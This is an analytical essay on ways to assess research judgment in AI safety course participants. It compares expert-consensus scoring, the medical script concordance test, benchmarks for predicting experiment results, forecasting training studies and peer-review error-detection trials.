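The main objection to this kind of scoring is that a participant can raise her score by learning what experts like. If Mira's agreement with the experts rises from chance to 75%, she may have learned to see why some projects are more valuable than others, or only which topics excite the people who run the field.

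Baig and colleagues gave AI models examples of each researcher's earlier scores and comments to see whether the models could learn that researcher's taste. The models often built a profile of the rater. One described a researcher as a cautious scorer who marked down ideas that relied on AI-generated data and gave a rare 4 only for concrete security measurements, then chose the proposal that fitted that description. Profiling didn't work reliably. When the examples were added to the scoring instructions, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Anthropic's Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. A person who spends three months with the same mentors might be better at learning their taste.

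A cruder rule could do surprisingly well. The team asked several models which proposal in each pair was newer, compared with existing research. The answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at between 0.36 and 0.51. Suppose a participant judges novelty well enough for a correlation r of 0.4, and picks the newer proposal every time without considering anything else. If the novelty ratings follow normal curves with equal spread, the gap between the curves is

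d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.87

standard deviations, and the rule gives the right answer Φ(d/2) = Φ(0.44), or about 67% of the time. That is better than any of the 19 models did with the standard instructions. Novelty is a perfectly good reason to like a proposal, but a fellow who always preferred the newer idea would waste a lot of time on new ideas that don't matter. The rule might also do worse on other proposals, since these correlations come from the 92 pairs themselves.

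The key also relies heavily on two researchers, who supplied 38 and 27 of the 92 answers, or about 70% of the test. Their answers may not reflect only their own taste. The instructions were to give preferences that "an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with", so the experts too may have partly deferred to common opinion.

In defence of the test, agreement on clear cases is a reasonable minimum standard for competence. The researcher who set the key gave 25 of the 50 proposals a 1 or 2, and only eight a 4 or 5. Most pairs therefore contain a weak proposal and a decent one. Someone who can't tell these apart, when several experienced researchers can, is probably missing something. An organiser who uses the test this way would act only on low scores, for example by offering extra help, so it would matter less that a high score might come from deference.

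A minimum standard needs a more reliable answer key than the current one, however. Baig and colleagues took a majority vote of the outside researchers, and the result differed from the answer key on 16 pairs. The vote was tied on six more, and another seven had no usable comparison. A participant who "failed" those 16 pairs would have agreed with most of the outside researchers. Using only the remaining 63 pairs would make the standard fairer, but the test would be shorter and noisier.

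Few real choices are clear, so a test that uses only clear cases leaves most of them out. After discussion, the researchers held 353 preferences between proposals written for the same question. They were strongly confident about 65 of these, and 19 of the 65 also had a gap of at least two points. The filters therefore removed about 95% of the preferences, including most of the contested ones, where independent judgment matters most. A fellow choosing a project has usually discarded the weak ideas already and is deciding between two that a mentor would accept. When Tom disagrees with a widely shared view for a good reason, the filters would probably remove the case, so the test can't reward him. If the case is kept, he will lose a mark.

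An organiser could help separate students' own judgment from their ability to predict experts by asking which proposal in each pair they would fund and which one most experts would fund. A student who gives the same answer to both questions every time may agree with the experts, but hasn't shown independence. Another student could predict the experts well while openly disagreeing with them. That student could then explain the disagreement in two sentences, and a grader could mark the explanation without knowing which proposal the student chose. This would make pairs that experts disagree about usable, because a reason such as "this experiment can't separate the two explanations" can be right or wrong even when there is no agreed winner.

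### The script concordance test in medicine

Medical schools have scored judgment by agreement with experts for decades, and researchers have argued at length about whether it works. The script concordance test, which Bernard Charlin and colleagues developed, measures how a doctor interprets new information when the diagnosis is uncertain. ("Script" is a psychologist's term for the organised knowledge about an illness that a doctor calls to mind on meeting a patient.)

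Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) give an example question in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*. A 63-year-old woman arrives at the emergency department with weakness on her left side. You are considering a brain abscess, and you learn that she had dental work a month ago. Does this make an abscess much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), neither less nor more likely (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2)?

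Questions like this are easy to write for AI safety. For example, a fellow thinks that mentioning monitoring makes a model lie less, then finds that the effect disappears when she rewords the instructions. Does her hypothesis become more or less likely, and by how much? Answering takes a minute and draws on the ability to spot flaws and know when to stop, which choosing between two proposals barely tests.

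Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe the usual scoring. A panel of experienced doctors takes the test first, and then

credit for an answer = experts who chose it / experts who chose the most popular answer

*Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson) illustrates this with ten experts, of whom seven choose +2, two choose +1 and one chooses 0. A student gets 7/7 = 1 for answering +2, 2/7 = 0.29 for +1, 1/7 = 0.14 for 0, and nothing for a negative answer. The final score is the average credit multiplied by 100. *Assessment in the Context of Uncertainty Using the Script Concordance Test* (Charlin, Gagnon and colleagues) points out that this score means little without the average and spread of the experts' own scores.

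Partial credit lets the test include questions on which competent people differ. Fournier and colleagues recommend keeping a good number of these, because questions on which the experts disagree moderately tend to separate experienced from inexperienced examinees better than questions on which they all agree. Very wide disagreement adds only noise. By that standard, the filters in TASTE were too strict. Not all test designers in medicine follow this advice. *Assessing decision-making skills with the Script Concordance Test (SCT) in clinical neurology* dropped every question on which the experts' answers didn't cluster around the most common one.

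The guidelines also call for at least 15 experts when the result matters. TASTE had four experts for each question, and each had discussed the proposals with one of the others.

### The evidence for and against the medical test

Scores on script concordance tests usually rise with experience. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, tested 155 people and found average scores of 51.6 for medical students, 71.2 for doctors training in the specialty and 76.7 for specialists. A test of clinical judgment ought to produce this pattern. Nobody has published the same comparison for TASTE, though it would be an obvious first step. If people with no background in AI safety scored 75% on the pairs, a course could not use them to measure research judgment.

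But the same pattern would appear if medical training taught people to think like their teachers, whether or not their teachers were right. A result in *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* fits this explanation rather well. The researchers scored the same test answers from 985 students against different panels of 20. The median score was 69.1 against doctors still in training, 67.1 against physicians with little experience and 65.4 against experienced physicians. The students agreed most with the people nearest to them in training. The differences are small, but they show that a score measures closeness to a particular group. Participants' TASTE scores could also change if someone re-marked them using a panel of senior researchers.

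Scores on the script concordance test correlate modestly with other assessments. *The relationship between script concordance test scores in an obstetrics-gynecology rotation and global performance assessments in the curriculum* (Monnier, Bedard and colleagues, 2011) reports correlations of 0.26 and 0.23 between 129 students' test scores and two overall assessments of their performance. The test had a reliability of 0.67. If the other assessments had a reliability of 0.5, Spearman's correction for unreliability would put the true correlations at 0.40 to 0.45, so the test and the assessments would overlap only partly in what they measure.

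A more damaging criticism is that the scoring rewards examinees for avoiding the ends of the scale. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, reanalysed an existing test and found that examinees could greatly improve their scores by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the actual examinees.

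A made-up test with two questions and ten experts shows how this can happen.

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1: experts | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Question 1: credit | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Question 2: experts | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 2: credit | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

A student who gets the direction right both times but overstates it, answering +2 and then −2, scores 40, while one who answers 0 both times without reading the questions scores 60. Cautious answers earn partial credit whichever direction is right, so the test partly measures how readily people use the ends of the scale.

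Lineberry and colleagues found two further problems. First, the scoring key can contradict itself. If five experts think a finding makes a diagnosis more likely and five think it makes the diagnosis less likely, both answers earn full credit, though they can't both be right. Second, the published reliability figures mostly measured how consistent scores were across questions. They didn't measure whether a different panel, or the same panel on another day, would have produced the same key. Lineberry and colleagues concluded that nobody should use this scoring method.

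Supporters of the test took the problem of cautious answers seriously. Lubarsky and colleagues pointed out that the 2013 result came from one test with a panel of only eight, so they repeated the calculation on three tests with at least 15 experts each. This time, someone who answered 0 to every question would have scored between 0.7 and 2.2 standard deviations below the average examinee, which is still far too high for someone who hasn't read the questions. On the radiation oncology test that Lambert and colleagues had used, that person would have scored 52.2, slightly above the average medical student's 51.6. There was no sign that any real examinee had answered this way.

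They partly remedied this by limiting the number of questions where 0 is the experts' most common answer. On the radiation oncology test, once such questions made up less than 7% of the total, the person who always answered 0 scored more than two standard deviations below the average. But those questions test whether a doctor can recognise that a piece of information is irrelevant. This is a large part of judgment in research, since many interesting results have no bearing on the question. Another possible remedy is to shorten the scale. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review covering German-speaking countries, attributes a proposal for a three-point scale to Lineberry's group. In the three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues examined, however, random guessing earned higher scores on a three-point scale than on a five-point one.

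A choice between two proposals has no middle answer, so TASTE avoids this particular loophole. Always picking the first proposal would score about 50%.

Scoring by agreement with experts doesn't protect against inconsistent experts. In *Experts' responses in script concordance tests*, Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019) asked ten gastroenterologists to answer 15 cases again, nine months after they had served on a panel. The doctors were confident, but their new answers matched their earlier ones only loosely, with a kappa of 0.33 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). After reading the other experts' reasons, they changed their answers in 20% of cases. In another 20%, they remarked that they wouldn't normally have considered the proposed action.

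If experts can't reproduce their own answers, a student's disagreement with them may only reflect how the experts felt that day. Baig and colleagues could check this easily by asking the researcher who supplied 38 answers to score the same proposals again. Ideally, the researcher would do this after forgetting the first scores but before the field had changed much, since a proposal that seemed new may no longer be new several months later.

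Educators have already used the medical test to evaluate courses, as Loggia, Meurant and colleagues did in *Pain Management in Older Adults*. The results are hardest to interpret when the teaching resembles the test. *A digital recipe for enhancing clinical reasoning* used a script concordance test to assess "learning by concordance", in which students answer similar questions and then see experts' answers and reasoning. Students taught this way should get better at matching experts, but the test can't show whether they also got better at medicine.

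The format has fewer problems when used for teaching. Fournier and colleagues describe courses for practising doctors in which participants answer alone, discuss their answers in small groups, and only then see the experts' answers. This is close to the procedure in TASTE, and it would fit easily into BlueDot's weekly calls. Contested proposals, which are useless for an answer key, would be the best material because participants would hear two experienced people give good reasons for opposite choices. The organisers would then need a different test of whether participants' judgment had improved.

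### Whether the experts' ratings predict good research

Experts can agree and still be wrong, so even perfect agreement would not show good judgment. Kahneman and Klein accept peer opinion only where there is evidence that it reflects real success. For research ideas, the most direct evidence comes from *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), which had people carry out the ideas.

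The ideas were about language models, on topics such as bias, factual accuracy and safety. Experts had written 19 of them, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Reviewers in an earlier study had scored all 43 as written proposals. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, within each person's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust details such as the choice of dataset but not the central method. Finally, 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

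| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

As written proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After people had carried the ideas out, the human ideas scored higher on all four. When each idea's ratings are averaged into one score, the human ideas' final lead is small enough to be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores did, and that difference is too large to be chance. A test that used the first ratings as its answer key would have marked people down for preferring the human ideas, even though the ratings after three months of work suggest that their judgment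 was at least as good as the experts'.

TASTE compares AI-written proposals only with each other, so it wouldn't matter if experts overrated them all by the same amount. It does matter whether the AI ideas that looked better on paper also turned out better. Si and colleagues found that, in most cases, scores from before the ideas were carried out correlated only weakly with scores from after. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the ones reviewers first found most exciting tended to get lower excitement scores afterwards.

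This is evidence against consensus scoring, but it is limited in several ways. With 24 ideas, a true correlation of 0.3 could easily come out near zero. Different reviewers scored the ideas before and after the projects were carried out, and if they agreed as poorly as the researchers in TASTE did at first, noise alone would hide much of any real correlation. Some of the variation in the finished projects came from the people doing the work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also much weaker than Opus 4.6, and its ideas may have sounded better than they were in a way that newer models' ideas don't. The clear cases in TASTE, with their two-point gaps, might predict project outcomes better than ratings in general do.

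The scores after execution are also expert opinions, though better informed, so even this study doesn't provide an outcome that is independent of taste. A reviewer reading a finished paper can see whether the method worked but still has to judge whether the question was worth asking. A safety project can also be valuable because it fails, if it shows that a popular technique doesn't work.

Repeating Si and colleagues' study for AI safety would cost roughly $120,000 in wages, bonuses and reviews for 43 projects at the rates they paid, before computing costs. A smaller version could take ten pairs of proposals from TASTE and have people who don't know which ones the experts preferred work on each proposal for two weeks. Ten pairs would be too few to validate the experts' choices as an answer key, but if the proposals they preferred did worse in seven or eight pairs, it would be hard to keep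 using that key. A cheaper alternative is to ask participants about results that have already been measured, such as which of two methods worked better, so that the answer doesn't depend on experts' preferences.

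## Predicting the results of experiments

To test prediction, an evaluator describes a study's design, hides the result and asks people what the researchers found. This is outcome scoring, and the skill it tests is useful in itself. Jaffe and Sherburn point out in *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI models' research taste, that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it and can use the computing time for an experiment whose result is uncertain.

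### Scoring a prediction

The simplest score is the number of correct answers, but an evaluator learns more by asking for probabilities. The usual way to mark them is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability a person gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (The original version adds the same penalty for the "no" side, which doubles every score.)

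Suppose Mira and Tom make three predictions about the study of whether a model lies less when its instructions mention monitoring.

| Prediction | Happened? | Mira | Penalty | Tom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying falls by at least half | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| It also falls in a second model | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| The drop survives a rewording | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
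| Brier score | | | 0.28 | | 0.16 |

Both leaned the right way twice and the wrong way once, so they would tie on a count of correct answers. But Mira was so sure of her wrong prediction about the rewording that she scored worse than someone who said 50% every time.

Exaggerating doesn't help. If someone really believes the probability is q but reports p, the penalty they should expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

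which is smallest when p equals q.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Mira looks overconfident, but three questions are too few to tell. Calibration alone also doesn't show good judgment. If an evaluator shows pairs of methods in random order, someone who always gives the first one a 50% chance of performing better will be well calibrated without knowing anything about the methods.

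A count of correct answers doesn't measure whether researchers know which results they can predict, and knowing this helps them decide which experiments to run. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and gave them to experts in the matching subfields. The experts got only about 20% right. They also rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. Some of that rise may come from the format, since a question with three or four options is easier than one that needs a number.

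### Twenty-five experts and 45 pairs of ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes the test closest to what an AI safety course would need. For each question, the test-taker reads about two research ideas with the same goal, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, and predicts which one performed better. Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract the ideas and their results from conference papers, and told it to leave the results out of the descriptions. The correct answer is the idea that did better on more of the benchmarks (standard tests) in the paper. Students with experience of reading AI papers then checked the 1,585 pairs in the test set against the original papers.

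For the human comparison, the team chose 45 pairs on five topics in language processing and recruited five researchers for each topic. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on their assigned topic. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair and cast 222 valid votes.

| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
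| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs | 29 | 64.4% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that their system beat the experts by a large amount. With only 45 pairs, though, the experts' score of 48.9% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the 16-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 20 points, so it could be due to chance. The gap may also understate the system's advantage, because the system had to pick the winner whichever idea was shown first, and Wen and colleagues describe no such rule for the experts.

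A majority vote should be more accurate than the individual voters if their mistakes are independent. Five people who are each right 60% of the time would have a correct majority 68% of the time, which is above the experts' range. Five people who are each right 55% of the time would have one 59% of the time, which is inside it. So the experts may have had a little skill, but probably not much, unless they tended to make the same mistakes.

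Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic after seeing how the experts did on the same pairs, so the 60.0% for those experts is not evidence of skill. If five people guessed on nine pairs by flipping coins, the highest scorer would get about 69% right on average.

The experts' agreement with each other also needs a comparison with coin-flipping. On average, an expert's vote matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement between reviewers at a major AI conference. But each vote counts towards its own majority. Five coin-flippers will split 5–0 in one case out of 16, 4–1 in five and 3–2 in ten, so their average agreement with the majority is

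(1/16 × 100%) + (5/16 × 80%) + (10/16 × 60%) = 68.75%

The experts agreed with each other only six points more often than chance would predict. The difference is about 3.5 standard errors, too large to be luck, so they shared some view of which ideas work, but it didn't make them more accurate. Wen and colleagues suspect that people are drawn to mathematically complex ideas, and found that the experts were often wrong when the simpler idea won.

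### If experts are close to chance

A test on which experienced researchers score 50% can't show that a course works. Beginners will also score about 50%, so a course could turn them into experienced researchers without changing their scores.

Such a result could mean that the outcomes are too noisy for anyone to predict, or that they are predictable but researchers haven't learned how. The fine-tuned model is some evidence for the second explanation. It got 77% of the full test set right, so the descriptions must contain useful information. But it could have been relying on shortcuts that have little to do with judgment, such as preferring the more specialised idea. Wen and colleagues checked 289 possible shortcuts by measuring the model's accuracy on the pairs where each one would give the wrong answer. For 34 of them, accuracy fell below 62%, which is still above 50%.

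The 45 pairs were also probably harder than usual, since the model did worse on them than on the full set. The experts might have beaten chance on more typical pairs.

Some other professionals are also bad at predicting the results of experiments. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a web page to different visitors to see which works better. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes a study in which 15 people with at least two years' experience of A/B testing predicted the results of 50 such tests. They were right 48.5% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50, so pooling their predictions didn't help.

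Experts did much better in *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018). Academics predicted how hard people would work at a task under 15 different arrangements of pay and encouragement. Their average forecast was close to the real results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. As a group, the academics were more accurate than non-experts, but not when DellaVigna and Pope scored only how people ranked the 15 arrangements.

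Experience may help people judge the size of an effect more than it helps them pick the winning method. That is a good reason not to ask only which of two methods won, since the answer wouldn't show how well participants judge size. In the monitoring study, an evaluator could ask participants how many percentage points the rate of lying will fall, and for a range they are 80% sure contains the answer.

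Before using a set of questions in a course, the organisers should try it on a few experienced researchers and a few beginners. If the experienced researchers do better on one type of question, the organisers should write more of that type. They shouldn't just keep the individual questions that the experienced researchers got right, because some of those will have been lucky guesses.

### Larger sets of questions

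Pairs of research ideas with known results are no longer scarce. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs from 724 public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on a benchmark, and kept 869 for testing. A small model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the rest, got 77.1% right, and GPT-5 without fine-tuning got 61.1%. A pair counted as right only if the model chose correctly with the ideas shown in each order, so guessing independently each time would score 25%.

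The same rule makes one of the earlier results hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues report that ordinary models such as o3 scored around 50%, no better than random guessing, but a guesser would score 50% only if it always stuck to its first answer. Newer models seem to have some ability to predict results. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), two models without special training chose the better of two machine-learning solutions 61.5% and 58.8% of the time, on 18,438 pairs. Always choosing the more complex solution would have scored 50.8%.

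Mule and colleagues didn't compare their models with people, so their results don't show whether the pairs would work for a course. But they sorted the pairs by the gap between the two methods' scores, which is a useful way to control difficulty. Their fine-tuned model got 71% right when the gap was small and about 85% when it was medium or large. Wider gaps might be easier for people too, although they weren't for GPT-5, which scored 62% on the small gaps and 56% on the largest.

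The pairs also test a narrow kind of knowledge, because they cover only language processing. On pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis, the same fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 46%. Mule and colleagues trained another version to give explanations, which sometimes justified the choice by calling one idea "more recent", even though the descriptions had no dates. Participants could also learn to choose whatever sounds newer. Because newer methods often do win on leaderboards, this would earn them marks without any thought about why a method should work.

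*TastyBench* tries to get closer to the choice of a research question by asking which papers gained citations fastest. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and narrowed them to 38. Models read short summaries of the ideas and picked the better project from each pair. For all three leading models tested, the resulting rankings poorly predicted how quickly the papers gained citations over their first 15 months. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of about 0.5 when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results.

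The team suspects that citation speed is a flawed measure. It may reflect the authors' fame or their access to computing power. All 38 papers describe experiments that worked, so the test can't measure whether a model recognises an idea that will fail. No humans took the test. Course participants could also do well by guessing which topics prominent people will back, much as they could under consensus scoring.

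### Whether short training improves forecasts

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The team won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions were generally about geopolitical events between a month and a year away, such as whether there would be a deadly incident in the South China Sea.

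The Project randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training or not. The training took an hour at most. It taught people to start from base rates (how often similar things have happened before), to average independent estimates, and to watch for common biases.

| Year | Trained | Untrained | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 3 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
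| 4 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

In the first year, another 113 people were instead trained to think through scenarios, and they improved by 11%. All of these differences were statistically significant. They amount to roughly 0.3 to 0.6 of the standard deviation between forecasters, which is a large effect for an hour of training.

The analysis covered only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so the groups may have differed slightly in who persisted. In the first year, part of the trained people's advantage came from revising their forecasts more often, which may reflect extra effort. That part would disappear on a course quiz where everyone answers once.

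It isn't clear how much of this would carry over to research. Base rates should help when researchers are too optimistic, as they often are. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers predicted whether repeats of five published studies would confirm the original findings. None of the repeats did. The researchers' average Brier score was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Someone who started from how often such findings hold up would probably have done better. But because all five repeats failed, anyone pessimistic enough would have scored well without being able to tell a good study from a bad one. To test that ability, an evaluator needs questions with a mixture of outcomes.

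Base rates are much less useful for pairs of ideas like those of Wen and colleagues, where each begins with a 50% chance. Such training can also improve a score without making anyone better at judging research. If Mira learns only that she is overconfident, and gives three predictions 67% instead of 90%, her Brier score improves from 0.28 to 0.22, but she still can't tell which of the three will fail. The change does help her, because she will waste less time on experiments she was wrongly sure about, but an evaluator should report it separately from the ability to tell likely results from unlikely ones.

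A course could test the transfer directly by giving a random half of its participants the hour of training, then having everyone predict the results of the same unpublished experiments.

Measuring participants' general forecasting ability, which seems to be fairly stable, would also help. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, note that people who have forecast accurately in the past tend to continue to do so. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in how accurately people forecast a wide range of events. The test includes tasks on base rates and on updating beliefs in response to evidence. If participants' scores on the research questions merely follow their scores on this test, the research questions measure general forecasting ability rather than research judgment.

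### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a participant can pick the better idea 60% of the time, which would be good by the standard of the experts. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this person from a guesser, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator needs

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

questions. At nine minutes each, that takes 29 hours, about as long as BlueDot's whole technical course. Detecting one person's rise from 50% to 60% takes even more, about 390 questions in each test, because both scores are noisy. The two tests together would take nearly 120 hours.

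Real forecasting tournaments face the same problem. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project writes in a newsletter article, also called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, that it takes around 100 questions to separate consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

Collecting enough answers is easier with a class. If 26 people each answer 15 questions, they supply 390 answers, so organisers could detect an average rise of ten points with two tests of a little over two hours each. This assumes that every answer is independent and that the two sets of questions are equally hard. Organisers can draw different questions for each participant from a large bank or swap the order of the sets for half the class, as with a repeated taste test.

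But an average rise of ten points is optimistic. If experienced researchers really score 60%, a course that brings beginners a third of the way there will raise the average by only about three points. Detecting a rise that small takes around 4,400 answers in each test, or nearly 170 per participant.

Choosing questions with more predictable results would help far more than lengthening the test. If skilled people can get 80% right, about 20 questions are enough to tell one of them from a guesser. The experts in *SciPredict* reached that accuracy on the questions they rated most feasible to predict. An evaluator could therefore have experienced researchers rate in advance how predictable each result is, and use mostly the questions they rate highly. However, some results are predictable only because they follow from textbook material, and questions about those belong in the knowledge quiz.

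Noise also limits how accurately anyone can predict an experiment's result. If mentioning monitoring cuts lying by 48% in one run and 53% in the next, nobody can reliably predict whether it falls by at least half. To measure this kind of noise, Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 machine-learning experiments rerun nine times each with new random seeds, after asking AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. On their scale, a forecaster who repeats the previous experiment's score has an error of 0.61. Even someone who knew the true average result of every experiment would have an error of at least 0.21, so about a third of the simple forecaster's error is unavoidable. The best models' error was about halfway between these two errors. A course could repeat its experiments a few times and drop any question whose answer changes between runs.

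### What a prediction score leaves out

A participant might perfectly predict which of two jailbreaking methods will succeed more often without knowing whether the field needs another one. *TastyBench* separates strategic taste (choosing a problem) from tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting their results). Predicting which of two methods will do better on a benchmark tests only part of tactical taste.

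An evaluator can measure more of tactical taste by letting people choose the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 experts to work on fixed machine-learning problems, with an AI system writing and running the code, and scored the final results. This tests both whether people expected a result and what they do when it surprises them. For example, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that. But the average expert attempt cost about $9,100, which is too much for most courses. Jaffe and Sherburn also acknowledge that their tasks don't measure how well people choose problems.

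An option that takes fewer resources is to show participants a half-finished project with its results so far and ask for the probability that the next experiment will improve on them. The models in *TasteVal* had similar information when they made their predictions. People who predict this well have part of the skill needed to decide when to stop a project, but they must also judge whether a small improvement is worth another month of work.

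Published results are also a selected sample. Researchers are more likely to write up a method that works, and they usually compare it with older methods that it beats. Suppose the new method wins in 80% of published comparisons, but only 30% of the ideas people try succeed. A participant who always backs the new method would score 80% on the test and then be wrong about most of her own projects. The pairs that Wen and colleagues made from Si and colleagues' experiments avoid much of this problem, because researchers carried out those ideas for a study of the ideas themselves, so the failures were included too. But there were only 33 usable pairs, and the fine-tuned model got 21 of them right.

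Participants can look up published results or remember them. Sehwag and colleagues switched off web search for the AI models they tested, since the models could have found the results instead of predicting them. Wen and colleagues discarded an expert's vote if the expert had read about both ideas. A course would have to supervise the test and ask participants which studies they recognised. It would also have to keep them from using AI, since a fine-tuned model may predict results better than they do.

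Unpublished experiments would solve both problems, and they are becoming cheap to produce. *SciPredict* cost $336,000, or about $830 per question, because experts wrote the questions from papers and checked them in several rounds. An AI system can now run small experiments on its own. In *TasteVal*, a full attempt at a problem by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. The attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn sampled for their forecasting test supplied nearly ten usable experiments each. At that rate, 390 questions would cost about $11,000. The organisers could include every experiment that ran properly, whatever its result, and write new questions for each cohort. They would still have to choose experiments that are relevant to safety.

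None of this works for claims about future AI systems, such as whether a monitoring method that catches today's models will catch much more capable ones. Many safety researchers care most about these claims, but a course can't wait for the answers. Even ordinary research can take too long. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, a study of doctors' predictions about their own trials, began in 2013 and didn't have results from 100 trials until 2019.

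Forecasting researchers sometimes avoid waiting for the outcome by scoring people against the average forecast of a large group. According to the newsletter article, this works almost as well as scoring against the outcome, which may be true for geopolitical questions. But this form of consensus scoring relies on the group being accurate. In Wen and colleagues' study, the experts' majority vote was inaccurate even about experiments that other researchers had already finished.

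## Finding planted flaws in a study

An evaluator can insert errors into a published paper and count how many a reader finds. She knows what the errors are, so she has an answer key without relying on experts' preferences or waiting for results. She can score the reader the same day, and there is little room for dispute because anyone can compare the altered paper with the original.

### What training did for medical reviewers

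The BMJ, a British medical journal, tried this on its own reviewers. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) randomly assigned 609 of them to a day of face-to-face training, a self-taught package based on the same material, or no training. The training covered what the journal's editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial.

For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues disguised three published papers about ways of organising medical care and put nine major and five minor errors into each. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study. They reviewed one before the training, another two or three months after it, and the last about six months later. In the first paper, they found an average of only 2.58 of the nine major errors, with no notable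 difference between the groups.

| Major errors found, out of nine | No training | Self-taught | Face-to-face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more error than untrained reviewers but still missed almost two-thirds of the errors. On the third, the differences were smaller and lost statistical significance after adjustment, so the team concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent.

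That conclusion is probably too pessimistic. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a review of ten trials, reports a trial of 418 reviewers in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These numbers match the results for the third paper in the BMJ trial when the two trained groups are combined. The difference is 0.55 errors (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90), so more than half of the original gain seems to have lasted. But Cochrane has little confidence in the estimate, and many reviewers had dropped out by then. Those who stopped after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued.

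The untrained group's average rose by 0.58 between the second and third papers, perhaps because the third was easier or because weaker reviewers had left. A course that used those two papers as its before and after tests, with no untrained group for comparison, would have shown a gain more than half as large as the effect of the training, even if it had taught nothing.

Of the workshop participants who answered, 81% thought their reviews would improve, but editors' ratings of the reviews rose by only 0.16 points on a five-point scale compared with the untrained group. The self-taught group's ratings rose by 0.29 points. The team had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.4 wouldn't matter to an editor.

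Error counts are also easier to mark consistently than overall quality. Two markers' counts of major errors agreed at 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement, while two editors' quality ratings agreed at 0.65. But the 0.91 shows only that the markers could tell whether a review mentioned an error, not that a reviewer who did well on one paper would do well on the next.

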